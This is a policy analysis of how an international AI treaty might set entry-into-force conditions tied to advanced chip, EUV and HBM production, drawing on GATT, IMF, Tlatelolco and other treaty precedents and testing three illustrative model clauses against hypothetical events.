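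Better forecasting would not have solved the problem. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes a 30-year race to develop EUV machines, with research under way in Japan, the United States and Europe by the 1980s. A drafter in 1995 could have known that EUV machines were coming, but not that a Dutch company would be the only one to sell them.

Leadership in logic chips moved more recently. Until the mid-2010s, Intel usually introduced each new generation first, mostly in American fabs. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in volume in 2018, while Intel was still struggling with its comparable 10 nm process. SK Hynix made the first HBM in 2013, so no treaty drafted before then could have mentioned it.

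### What the planned fabs would change

The OECD also records fabs that companies are building or planning. For logic below 20 nm, these would add capacity for 0.62 million wafers a month in the United States, in 8-inch equivalents, 0.47 million in Taiwan, and 0.52 million across four other economies. If companies built all of this and closed nothing, the shares would change as follows, starting from a world total of about 3.5 million (3.46 million before rounding).

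| | Capacity, September 2025 | Share | Capacity with planned fabs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1.55 million | 45% | 2.02 million | 40% |
| United States | 0.84 million | 24% | 1.46 million | 29% |
| World | 3.46 million | 100% | 5.07 million | 100% |

Taiwan would remain the only state able to block a two-thirds threshold alone. At a 75 per cent threshold, the United States would also gain a veto, because its share would rise past 25 per cent. At 90 per cent, China would lose its veto because other countries were building faster, unless it added about 120,000 wafers a month.

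Planned production is a poor basis for giving a state a veto. The OECD expects Japan to become one of the five largest producers of advanced logic, which presumably depends in part on Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido. Rapidus has $15 billion in state backing but has not begun commercial production. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company missed a target to demonstrate working SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, by the summer of 2026. CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reports that in December the company postponed production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, although it still expects to make others a year earlier.

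Rapidus also exposes a gap in the sample capability test, which a state meets by hosting a fab "able to start" a certain number of wafers. A fab can start wafers long before it produces a working chip, so Japan could gain a veto from a factory that had never supplied a customer. The test should require that the fab has delivered working chips.

### China's new tools and memory

China might become a supplier of lithography machines and HBM while a treaty awaits ratification. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun mass-producing immersion lithography machines, according to a source quoted in The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130.

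If ASML's output stayed at 130 and the Chinese plan succeeded, China's share of these machines, not counting the few Nikon makes, would rise in a year from about 4 to 13 per cent, enough to block a 90 per cent threshold. If the treaty also counted the roughly 65 EUV machines ASML expected to make in 2026, China's share would be 9 per cent, just short of a veto. Both figures exaggerate China's position, because its machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's.

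Chinese EUV machines are further off. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* relays a Reuters report that engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. It generates EUV light but, as of that report, had made no working chips. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that in October 2026 a start-up displayed, but did not switch on, a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. ASML's early NXE:3400 machines had at least 125 watts, which was still too little for high-volume production. But a treaty adopted now could plausibly still be awaiting ratifications in 2030. If it still used 2026 data, Dutch ratification would satisfy the lithography requirement even if a second supplier was operating outside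 the treaty.

In HBM, the memory maker CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E in late 2026. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips were usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* reports that CXMT is three to five years behind the leading makers and intends to expand capacity in 2027. It can build on its large capacity for ordinary memory. Its three fabs can each make about 100,000 wafers a month, and new ones could take the total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

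The choice of unit matters more when yields are low. If CXMT started a tenth of the world's HBM wafers and a quarter of its chips worked, against 70 per cent elsewhere, it would supply less than 4 per cent of the usable memory. At a 90 per cent threshold, China would be on the edge of a veto if the treaty counted wafers, but far below it if the treaty counted working memory.

### How a criterion freezes

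A production criterion can become as rigid as a list of names if its terms are fixed. For example, if 2025 is the only reference year, the required states are already settled, even if nobody has written their names down.

A fixed technical cut-off goes out of date more gradually. NVIDIA's V100 was a leading AI processor in 2018 but falls below the suggested cut-off of 50 million transistors per square millimetre. In ten years, chips for cheap household goods may meet that cut-off, and a state that made only those chips could gain a veto. Drafters could refer instead to the two newest generations in volume production, but someone would have to decide when a new generation had begun, and manufacturers choose the generation names.

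The choice of technology is harder to future-proof. EUV machines use light at 13.5 nm, so a machine that printed finer patterns with a shorter wavelength would fall outside the definition. Defining a tool by what it can print would avoid this, but inspectors would need to test the machine, and the results would depend on the materials and methods used with it. A future design might also put all the memory on the processor itself. South Korea would then keep a veto because it makes HBM, even though AI developers no longer needed it.

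### Which year's figures to use

Data fixed at adoption give governments the most certainty. A legislature voting on ratification knows which other states must join, and fabs built later cannot change that list. The data should come from a date before negotiations become serious, so that no government can rush a fab into production to gain a veto. The Montreal Protocol used consumption data from 1986, the year before its adoption. Fixed data suit a treaty that governments expect to enter into force within two or three years, but the longer ratification takes, the less the required states will match the current major chip producers.

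A rolling average over several recent years prevents a single fire, strike or sales boom from giving a state a veto or taking one away, but it recognises lasting changes late. In Chuma and Aoshima's figures, ASML's share was 20 per cent in 1997, 23 in 1998, 29 in 1999 and 30 in 2000. With a threshold of 75 per cent, annual data would have given the Netherlands a veto in 1999, when its share passed 25 per cent. On a three-year average, its share that year was 24 per cent, so the veto would have come in 2000. A one-year lag seems a small drawback given the steadier figures, though ratifying states still could not be sure which states would be required by the end.

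Using the latest data whenever a state ratifies gives the most accurate picture but the least certainty. The states that have joined could come within a percentage point of the threshold, then fall back because a non-party opened a fab. A hold-out could cause this deliberately. Suppose it makes 9 of the world's 100 units and the threshold is 90 per cent. If it adds 1.2 units while other states' output stays the same, its share rises just above 10 per cent and it gains a veto. A government that already planned to expand its industry would gain this veto without spending anything extra.

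Sources disagree most about the latest figures. The Standard reports that CXMT had 10 per cent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while Asianet Newsable reports 7 per cent. Both attribute their figure to Counterpoint Research.

If the date for measuring production moves, the drafters must decide whether new data alone can bring the treaty into force. For example, if the largest hold-out closed a fab, the ratifying states' share of production could pass the threshold without a new ratification. Governments might then become bound because new statistics were released. A clause could also require a new ratification, but the treaty would then have to wait for another state to ratify, perhaps one with no chip industry, even after the threshold had been met. It is probably better to let the data trigger entry into force and give everyone a fixed period of notice.

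### Changing the terms before anyone is a party

Before the treaty enters into force, a conference of the parties cannot add a required state, move a node cut-off or replace a discontinued database, although most modern treaties that need regular updates leave them to such a conference. The treaty has no parties at that stage. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has consented to a treaty is a contracting state, and it becomes a party only once the treaty is in force for it. The convention's rules on amendment are also written for parties.

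The contracting states may not have agreed to such a change either. Adding a required state puts no legal duty on that state, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. But states that have already ratified may have to wait longer for the treaty to enter into force, and in the meantime they must refrain from defeating its purpose. The Vienna Convention lifts that duty if entry into force is unduly delayed, but it does not define undue delay.

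Removing a required state is more serious than adding one. A government may have ratified only because the treaty could not bind it before a rival joined. Suppose the United States ratified on the understanding that a 90 per cent threshold gave China a veto. If the planned fabs then reduced China's share to 8 per cent, an update could bring the treaty into force for the United States while China stayed out. Contracting states therefore have a stronger claim to be consulted when a veto is lost than when one is gained.

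Governments have sometimes rescued a stalled treaty by adopting another one. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, which needed 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage. A protocol of 1978 absorbed the convention, postponed one of its hardest annexes and entered into force in 1983. Rules on the safety of fishing vessels took longer. The Torremolinos convention of 1977 failed to attract enough ratifications, and so did a 1993 protocol that required 15 states with 14,000 large vessels. In 2012 governments adopted a third agreement, which needed 22 states but only 3,600 vessels. A new text solves the problem of consent, because each state decides again whether to join. But 35 years passed between the first fishing-vessel treaty and the third, and even one such round would take too long for a chip treaty.

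The law of the sea offers a quicker method. Sixty states had ratified the 1982 convention by November 1993, but most industrial countries rejected its rules on seabed mining. In July 1994, four months before the convention entered into force, governments adopted an agreement that rewrote those rules. A state that had already ratified the convention could sign the new agreement and, unless it objected, would be bound a year after the agreement's adoption without having to ratify again.

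The simplest solution is to put the updating rule in the original text. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty can enter into force in whatever way it provides, and its clauses on entry into force apply from the day of adoption. A state that ratifies a treaty with a rolling reference period has consented to the formula and to whichever states the formula later identifies. This argument is strong when the update is arithmetic, but weaker if a committee can choose a new technology or threshold, because a legislature could not have predicted the result.

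Under UN practice, contracting states can also withdraw their ratification before the treaty enters into force. Italy did so with the Fish Stocks Agreement in 1999 because it wanted to ratify together with the rest of the EU. A chip treaty could state this right expressly and give governments several months to use it after each update. Some would leave, and their production would no longer count, so an update meant to keep the treaty relevant could push it further from the threshold.

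### Bodies that pick the most important states

International organisations have long had to decide which members lead an industry, mostly to fill seats on governing bodies. The stakes there are lower because a state that loses a seat can try again at the next selection, whereas a mistake in an entry-into-force condition could let a treaty take effect too early or block it altogether.

The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves places on its board for the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and for the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten. The outgoing board chooses them every year. The agency's statute sets no measure of advancement, so the board can choose on political grounds. In 1977 it dropped apartheid South Africa and gave Africa's place to Egypt, although South Africa mined uranium and was developing its own enrichment process.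 The board may well have been right to isolate South Africa, but it did not apply the technical test in doing so.

The agency's experience also shows that a number fixed in the text is slow to change. After China joined in 1984, members decided to raise the number of leading states from nine to ten, but this required an amendment to the statute, which took effect only in 1989. For the first board, the statute left the selection to a preparatory commission that had begun work on the day the statute opened for signature. This is evidence that governments will let a temporary body judge technological importance. But they did not use that judgement for entry into force, which required 18 ratifications, including at least three from the five states named in the statute (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States).

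The International Labour Organization reserves seats for states of "chief industrial importance". India protested when the first list, in 1919, left it out. It had a large industrial workforce and a long railway network, but measures per head made it look minor. The founding treaty let the Council of the League of Nations settle such disputes, and in 1922 the Council gave seats to India and Canada. The outcome depended on whether industry was measured in total or per head, much as the outcome for China could depend on whether the criterion measures wafers or working memory.

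The ILO later took over these decisions. An impartial committee now examines the question before the governing body decides, and a state can appeal to the organisation's annual conference. The decision stands during the appeal, so a government cannot freeze the process by appealing. A chip treaty could copy that rule for decisions that add required states. The rule would be riskier if the disputed decision removed the last obstacle to entry into force, because an appeal might succeed after inspections had begun.

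The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most precise wording. Sixteen of the 41 seats on its executive council normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, "as determined by internationally reported and published data". Each region chooses its own members and may also weigh other regional factors. The data requirement leaves states less room to dispute who qualifies, but they can still disagree. The regional quotas also let a state with a modest industry win a seat when a much larger producer elsewhere does not. Such quotas would make little sense for chip producers, most of which are in East Asia.

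Two of these selections do affect entry into force, though only for amendments. A change to the ILO's constitution needs ratification by two-thirds of its members, including five of the ten states of chief industrial importance. States are slow to give up their own privileges, and for decades too few of the ten ratified a 1986 amendment that would abolish the reserved seats. An amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needs ratification by, among others, every party that sat on the atomic energy agency's board when the proposal was circulated. That clause is the closest precedent for a chip treaty because it draws the required states from a body whose membership changes and fixes the list on a known date, though no amendment has ever tested it.

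### Frozen categories

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so none of them qualifies. India could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. The definition no longer covers every state that has nuclear weapons. This was partly intended, because a later or moving cutoff would have let a government gain recognised nuclear status by testing a bomb.

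Drafters of a chip criterion have a milder version of the same worry. If a new fab can win its host country a veto, governments have one more reason to build fabs, and a treaty meant to restrain AI would encourage more chip production. A fixed qualifying date removes that incentive. But few governments would spend $20 billion on a fab just to gain a veto, so the incentive would mostly affect projects already under consideration.

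The UN climate convention of 1992 divided countries into lists. Its Annex I contains the states that were then members of the OECD and the industrialised countries of the former Soviet bloc. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, and China became the largest emitter in the following decade, but none of them moved to the annex. The convention called for a review of the lists by the end of 1998, but any change needed the approval of the state concerned. Turkey later secured its removal from a separate list of states that were supposed to provide finance. Malta and Cyprus later joined Annex I at their own request, but no major emerging economy volunteered for the extra duties.

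States would lobby to be added to a list of required chip producers and refuse to be removed, because being on it brings a veto and no extra duties. If each change needed the approval of the state concerned, the list could only grow.

### Who could make the update

The four likeliest candidates are a conference of signatories, a preparatory commission, an expert panel and the depositary.

A conference of signatories would have the most political authority, but a state with no intention of ratifying could sign and then vote to raise the threshold. Limiting votes to contracting states would prevent that, though in the early years it might leave the decision to a handful of small countries with no chip industry. It would also exclude producers that were waiting for their legislatures to approve the treaty. A conference is better suited to rare decisions, such as replacing HBM with a successor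 technology, than to a calculation every few years.

The preparatory commission that certifies production shares could also recalculate them. It would already have the data and staff, and it could work between conferences. The drawback is that its members would be governments, many of which would know how the result affected them. A chip commission would also need an express mandate to change the list of required states, a power the test-ban treaty's commission does not have.

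An expert panel could judge whether a process counted as a new generation or whether a Chinese machine worked. Its members would need access to company secrets, and many of the best-qualified people have worked for TSMC, ASML or their suppliers. Governments probably wouldn't let the panel decide alone who could veto a security treaty. The ILO's arrangement, in which an impartial committee reports before a political body decides, is a better model.

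The depositary should have the smallest role, because a UN official who decided that South Korea had gained a veto and China had lost one would soon be accused of taking sides. The depositary could still apply new figures that others had certified. It could also circulate proposed changes and record objections, as depositaries already do when they correct errors in a treaty's text.

An illustrative clause could divide the work in this way:

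> The Preparatory Commission shall recalculate the production shares every [three] years after the adoption of this Treaty, using the mean of the latest [three] calendar years. The new shares shall apply [180] days after publication. Until then, any contracting State may withdraw its instrument of ratification. On the advice of the Expert Panel, the Commission may propose changes to the products and technical limits in Annex 3. A change shall apply unless [one-third] of the contracting States object within [180] days.

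The three-year interval is a compromise. Leadership in lithography took about a decade to pass from one country to another, so annual updates would mostly add disputes. But a new fab can go from construction to production in three or four years, and Chinese output of immersion machines may quadruple in a single year.

The one-third rule is more contestable. If a single objection were enough, the first small state to ratify could block every later change to the technical limits. Under a one-third rule, a contracting state may have to accept a change it opposed unless it withdraws from the treaty. Most governments might tolerate that, but the United States or China would probably insist on fixed definitions or the power to reject a change alone.

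## Clauses that combine a list with a criterion

Negotiators can also name the states in a treaty annex, give each a percentage share, and have the treaty take effect once the ratifying states' shares reach a set total. Other treaties require a minimum number of ratifications from a defined group, or let each government decide which conditions it will insist on. Four agreements show how these combinations have worked.

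### Trade shares in an annex

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 was to enter into force once governments with 85 per cent of the participants' external trade had accepted it. Annex H listed each participant's share, so nobody had to collect trade statistics later. According to a copy in the National Library of New Zealand, the first shares were based on average trade in 1938 and the latest 12 months available, presumably to leave out the war years. A review in 1954–55 replaced them with shares based on averages for 1949 to 1953.

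With the threshold at 85 per cent, any government with more than 15 per cent of the trade had a veto. In the revised annex, the United States had 20.6 per cent and Britain 20.3. France and Canada had 15.4 per cent between them, so they could block the agreement together. The WTO's *Article XXVI*, a chapter of its legal index to GATT, also reproduces a second column of shares, for use if Japan joined before the agreement had enough acceptances. With Japan's 2.3 per cent included, France and Canada's combined share fell to 15.0 per cent, and they could no longer block the agreement. Japan joined in 1955. A chip treaty could prepare for a planned fab in the same way, for example with one column that counts Rapidus's factory in Hokkaido and one that leaves it out.

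The governments that accepted the agreement never accounted for close to 85 per cent of the trade. Liberia accepted in 1950 but withdrew in 1953. Haiti, with 0.1 per cent of the trade, accepted in 1952, and no other government followed. The American and British vetoes cannot explain this, because the other small trading countries did not accept either.

A better explanation is that governments already had most of what they wanted. Under a separate protocol, they had agreed to apply GATT provisionally, before it was in force. They applied the tariff cuts at once and the general trade rules "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". A government could therefore keep an older law that broke the rules, and full acceptance would have ended that exemption. In 1955 the members agreed unanimously that a government could accept GATT and still keep the exemption, subject to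 yearly reviews. No government did so, probably because accepting brought no benefit, and this probably mattered more than the fear of losing the exemption. The members discussed full acceptance again in 1965, 1977 and 1990. GATT had 128 members by January 1995, when the WTO began to replace it, but it had still not entered into force.

Provisional application gave GATT working members who could meet and update Annex H before the agreement was in force. But it also removed the pressure to accept the agreement. Provisional limits on chips would carry a further risk, because a government would restrain its own fabs before its rival had joined. Provisionally applying only the reporting rules and training inspectors would be safer.

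### Quotas at the International Monetary Fund

At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, governments assigned each country a quota, which set how much it would pay into the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) were to enter into force once governments with 65 per cent of the quotas had signed and deposited their acceptances.

The United States had $2.75 billion of the $8.8 billion in quotas, or 31 per cent, so it could not block the fund by itself. But the Soviet Union, with almost 14 per cent, did not sign, and its absence gave the United States a veto, much as the American refusal later gave Russia a veto over Kyoto.

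The articles took effect on 27 December 1945, when 22 governments with about 77 per cent of the quotas had completed both steps. Britain's 15 per cent was essential, because without it the governments that had completed both steps by the end of the year would have had 64.5 per cent.

The end of the year mattered because original members could not sign after 31 December. If the articles were not in force by then, the United States also had to return the small advances that signatories had paid towards the fund's expenses. A deadline like this gives governments a reason to hurry, and the test-ban treaty has no such deadline. It is hard to say how much the deadline helped, because many of the signatories had just come out of a war and had good reason to want the fund's money.

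The articles also divided the start into two steps. Members could set up the fund once those with 65 per cent of the quotas had joined, but it could not begin currency transactions until members with the same share had qualified to use it. A chip treaty could similarly create the inspectorate once an early group of states had ratified, with the limits taking effect only after the main producers had joined.

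Assigned shares prevent disputes about data, but negotiators might raise a state's share as a favour and give it a veto that its fabs do not justify.

### Pioneer investors in the deep seabed

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which rewrote the law of the sea's mining rules, needed the consent of 40 states. At least seven of them had to come from a group of states involved in early seabed exploration, and at least five of those seven had to be developed states.

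The group came from a 1982 conference resolution that itself combined a list with a criterion. It named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, along with the home states of four mining consortia, including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Developing states could qualify later. A state or its companies also had to have spent at least $30 million on exploration, according to the United Nations' *Pioneer Investors*. China, which the resolution did not name, registered as the fifth investor in 1991, according to vLex's *Preparatory Commission welcomes China as fifth pioneer investor*.

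More than 40 states had consented by the end of 1995, but the agreement did not meet its full condition until 28 June 1996, when the Netherlands ratified, according to the status record in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. Germany, Italy, France and Japan had already joined, so the Netherlands was evidently the fifth developed state from the group. The United States signed the agreement but never ratified it. That would have blocked the agreement under a named list that included the United States, but this formula accepted any five of the developed pioneers.

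The formula works when the members of the group can replace one another, but chip producers mostly cannot. For example, a treaty that required any five of eight producing states could take effect without Taiwan.

This agreement also applied provisionally, from 16 November 1994, to governments that did not opt out. Unlike GATT's, this provisional application had a time limit and would have ended after four years if too few of the pioneers had joined. The limit may have encouraged them to join, although the stakes were low. Russia noted when it joined that experts expected no industrial mining for at least 10 to 15 years.

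### Tlatelolco's waiver

The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its full conditions are even more demanding than those of the test-ban treaty. OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), the text published by the treaty's own agency, sets four:

- Every eligible state in the region has ratified.
- Outside states responsible for territories in the region have ratified a first protocol, which extends the ban to those territories.
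- Every nuclear-armed state has ratified a second protocol, which forbids it to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the parties.
- The parties have concluded inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Each state may waive any or all of these conditions for itself, either when it ratifies or later. If it waives them all, the treaty binds it immediately.

The treaty entered into force in April 1969, two years after it opened for signature, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*. It was in force for 23 states by January 1989, according to *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*. Cuba, the last eligible state, ratified in October 2002, so without the waiver the treaty would have taken 35 years to enter into force.

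The waiver did less to bring in the states that mattered most, Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes. Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not waive the remaining conditions until 1994, the year Argentina ratified. In a chip treaty, too, states without fabs would probably waive the conditions first, and the United States and China would insist on each other's participation.

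Tlatelolco also covers new nuclear powers. If one emerges after the treaty is in force throughout the region, a state that never waived the third condition can ask to suspend the treaty for itself until the new power ratifies the second protocol. A chip treaty could likewise let a party suspend its limits if a large producer emerged outside the treaty.

The treaty also lets a state withdraw its waiver immediately, although leaving the treaty itself takes three months. This rule would be dangerous to copy, because a chip producer could then drop its limits without notice, whereas Finke recommends four months' notice for AI agreements.

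### Three model clauses

The three model clauses below and the test that follows them were written for this reference and do not come from any treaty or draft AI treaty. In all three clauses, "State" includes a separate customs territory, so that Taiwan can ratify.

The named list uses the six producers on the short list:

> This Treaty shall enter into force 90 days after China, Japan, the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea, the United States and the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu have all deposited their instruments of ratification.

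The coverage threshold names its data source:

> This Treaty shall enter into force 90 days after the deposit of instruments of ratification by States that together host at least two-thirds of world capacity for logic chips below 20 nm, according to the latest figures published by the OECD.

The hybrid names two states, sets a threshold for the rest and adds a review:

> 1. This Treaty shall enter into force 90 days after instruments of ratification have been deposited by China, the United States, and other States that together host at least two-thirds of the capacity for logic chips below 20 nm outside those two countries, according to the OECD's latest published figures.
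>
> 2. If this Treaty has not entered into force [three] years after its adoption, the Depositary shall convene the States that have ratified it. By a two-thirds majority, they may waive any requirement of paragraph 1. The Treaty shall enter into force 90 days later among the States that have by then accepted the waiver in writing.

The hybrid names China and the United States because an AI treaty would need both in any case. The rest of the world can produce about 2.23 million logic wafers a month, and Taiwan accounts for 1.55 million of them, or about 70 per cent. Taiwan's ratification is therefore necessary and, for now, sufficient to meet the threshold, even though the clause does not name Taiwan beside China.

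The review borrows from the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Its vote cannot bind a government that does not accept the waiver, unlike the conference vote that several governments rejected for the nuclear test ban. Governments might therefore find this vote easier to tolerate.

### Four events

The test uses the OECD's 2025 figures for shares of world capacity in logic chips below 20 nm: Taiwan has about 45 per cent, the United States 24, China 11 and all other producers 20.

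| Event | Named list | Coverage threshold | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One major producer refuses | Any of the six blocks | Only Taiwan can block alone | China, Taiwan or the United States blocks for three years, after which willing states may start without it |
| A new producer appears after adoption | No change, and the treaty can start without it | World total rises, so more ratifications may be needed | Total outside China and the United States rises, so Taiwan may no longer be enough |
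| Two sources differ by two points near the threshold | No effect | The OECD's figure decides | The OECD's figure decides, but only for capacity outside China and the United States |
| A ratifying producer withdraws before entry into force | Blocks if it is one of the six | Blocks if the remaining share is below two-thirds | Blocks if it is China, Taiwan or the United States, or if the rest fall below two-thirds |

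#### A refusal

If Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands refuses to join, only the named list would prevent the treaty from taking effect. The other two clauses count only logic chips, so the treaty could take effect without South Korea, the main producer of high-bandwidth memory, or the Netherlands, the only producer of EUV machines.

Under the coverage threshold, the treaty could take effect if China joined without the United States. But China would probably refuse as well, and the two refusals together would keep the treaty from taking effect.

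Under the hybrid, the treaty cannot take effect without the United States unless other governments choose to waive that requirement at a review after three years. China and the United States would each be unlikely to accept a waiver for the other. The review is more promising if the obstacle is Taiwan's legal status, because governments could waive Taiwan's formal ratification once its fabs were under equivalent inspection arrangements.

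#### A new producer

If a state that now makes no advanced chips opened fabs with capacity for 400,000 wafers a month, roughly as much as China has today, world capacity would rise from 3.46 million to 3.86 million. The named list would not change, and the treaty could enter into force without covering the new fabs.

Under the coverage threshold, Taiwan and the United States could no longer bring the treaty into force by themselves, because their combined share would fall from 69 per cent to 62. Under the hybrid, Taiwan's share of the capacity outside China and the United States would fall from about 70 per cent to 59, so other states with about 200,000 wafers a month of capacity would also have to ratify, which could be the newcomer or existing producers.

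The newcomer would not have a veto under either clause. To gain one, it would need more than 1.7 million wafers a month under the coverage threshold but about 1.1 million under the hybrid, because the hybrid compares its output with a smaller total.

#### A dispute over data

Suppose the ratifying states have 67.5 per cent of capacity by the OECD's figures and 65.5 per cent by another data supplier's. If the clause names the OECD, its figure counts and the treaty enters into force. That figure could still be wrong, so the treaty would still need the audit and objection procedure.

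The hybrid avoids the most difficult part of the count, Chinese capacity, because China must ratify however much it produces. Hidden or misclassified Chinese fabs therefore cannot change the result. But errors elsewhere matter more, because they are measured against a smaller total. A mistake of 70,000 wafers a month is two percentage points of world capacity but about three points of the capacity outside China and the United States.

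#### A withdrawal

Suppose China, Taiwan and the United States, which together have 80 per cent of world capacity, have ratified. If China withdraws, Taiwan and the United States still meet the coverage threshold with 69 per cent, but the named list and the hybrid clause are no longer satisfied. If the United States withdraws, China and Taiwan have 56 per cent, and none of the three clauses is satisfied.

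The timing of a withdrawal exposes a gap in all three texts. Each starts a 90-day wait once states have met the condition. If Taiwan withdrew on the 60th day, a literal reading would let the wait continue and the treaty enter into force without it. One more sentence would prevent this:

> If a withdrawal during the 90 days means the condition is no longer met, the period shall end, and a new 90-day period shall begin when the condition is met again.

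### The price of the hybrid

The hybrid gives three producers a veto, compared with six under the named list and one under the coverage threshold. Unlike the coverage threshold, the hybrid gives vetoes to the United States and China, neither of which has ratified the test-ban treaty.

The hybrid also takes more drafting than the coverage threshold, which needs one calculation. It requires a conference with voting rules, a way to record who has accepted a waiver, and a separate total that leaves out two countries. A legislature that approved the original condition might want to vote again before its government accepted a weaker condition.

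After a waiver, some ratifying states would be parties and others would not. If the treaty restricted sales to non-parties, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, a government that had ratified but insisted on the original condition would face the same restrictions as one that had rejected the treaty. The drafters would have to exempt such governments for a time or accept that the waiver puts pressure on them.

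Some governments might also delay ratification to see whether others will start without them. If no major producer accepted the waiver, a group of states without fabs could bring the treaty into force among themselves. Requiring a minimum share of world capacity would prevent that, but any minimum above 55 per cent would give Taiwan a veto that the review could not remove.

Separate two-thirds thresholds for high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines would bring in South Korea and the Netherlands but leave Japan as the only state on the named list without a veto.
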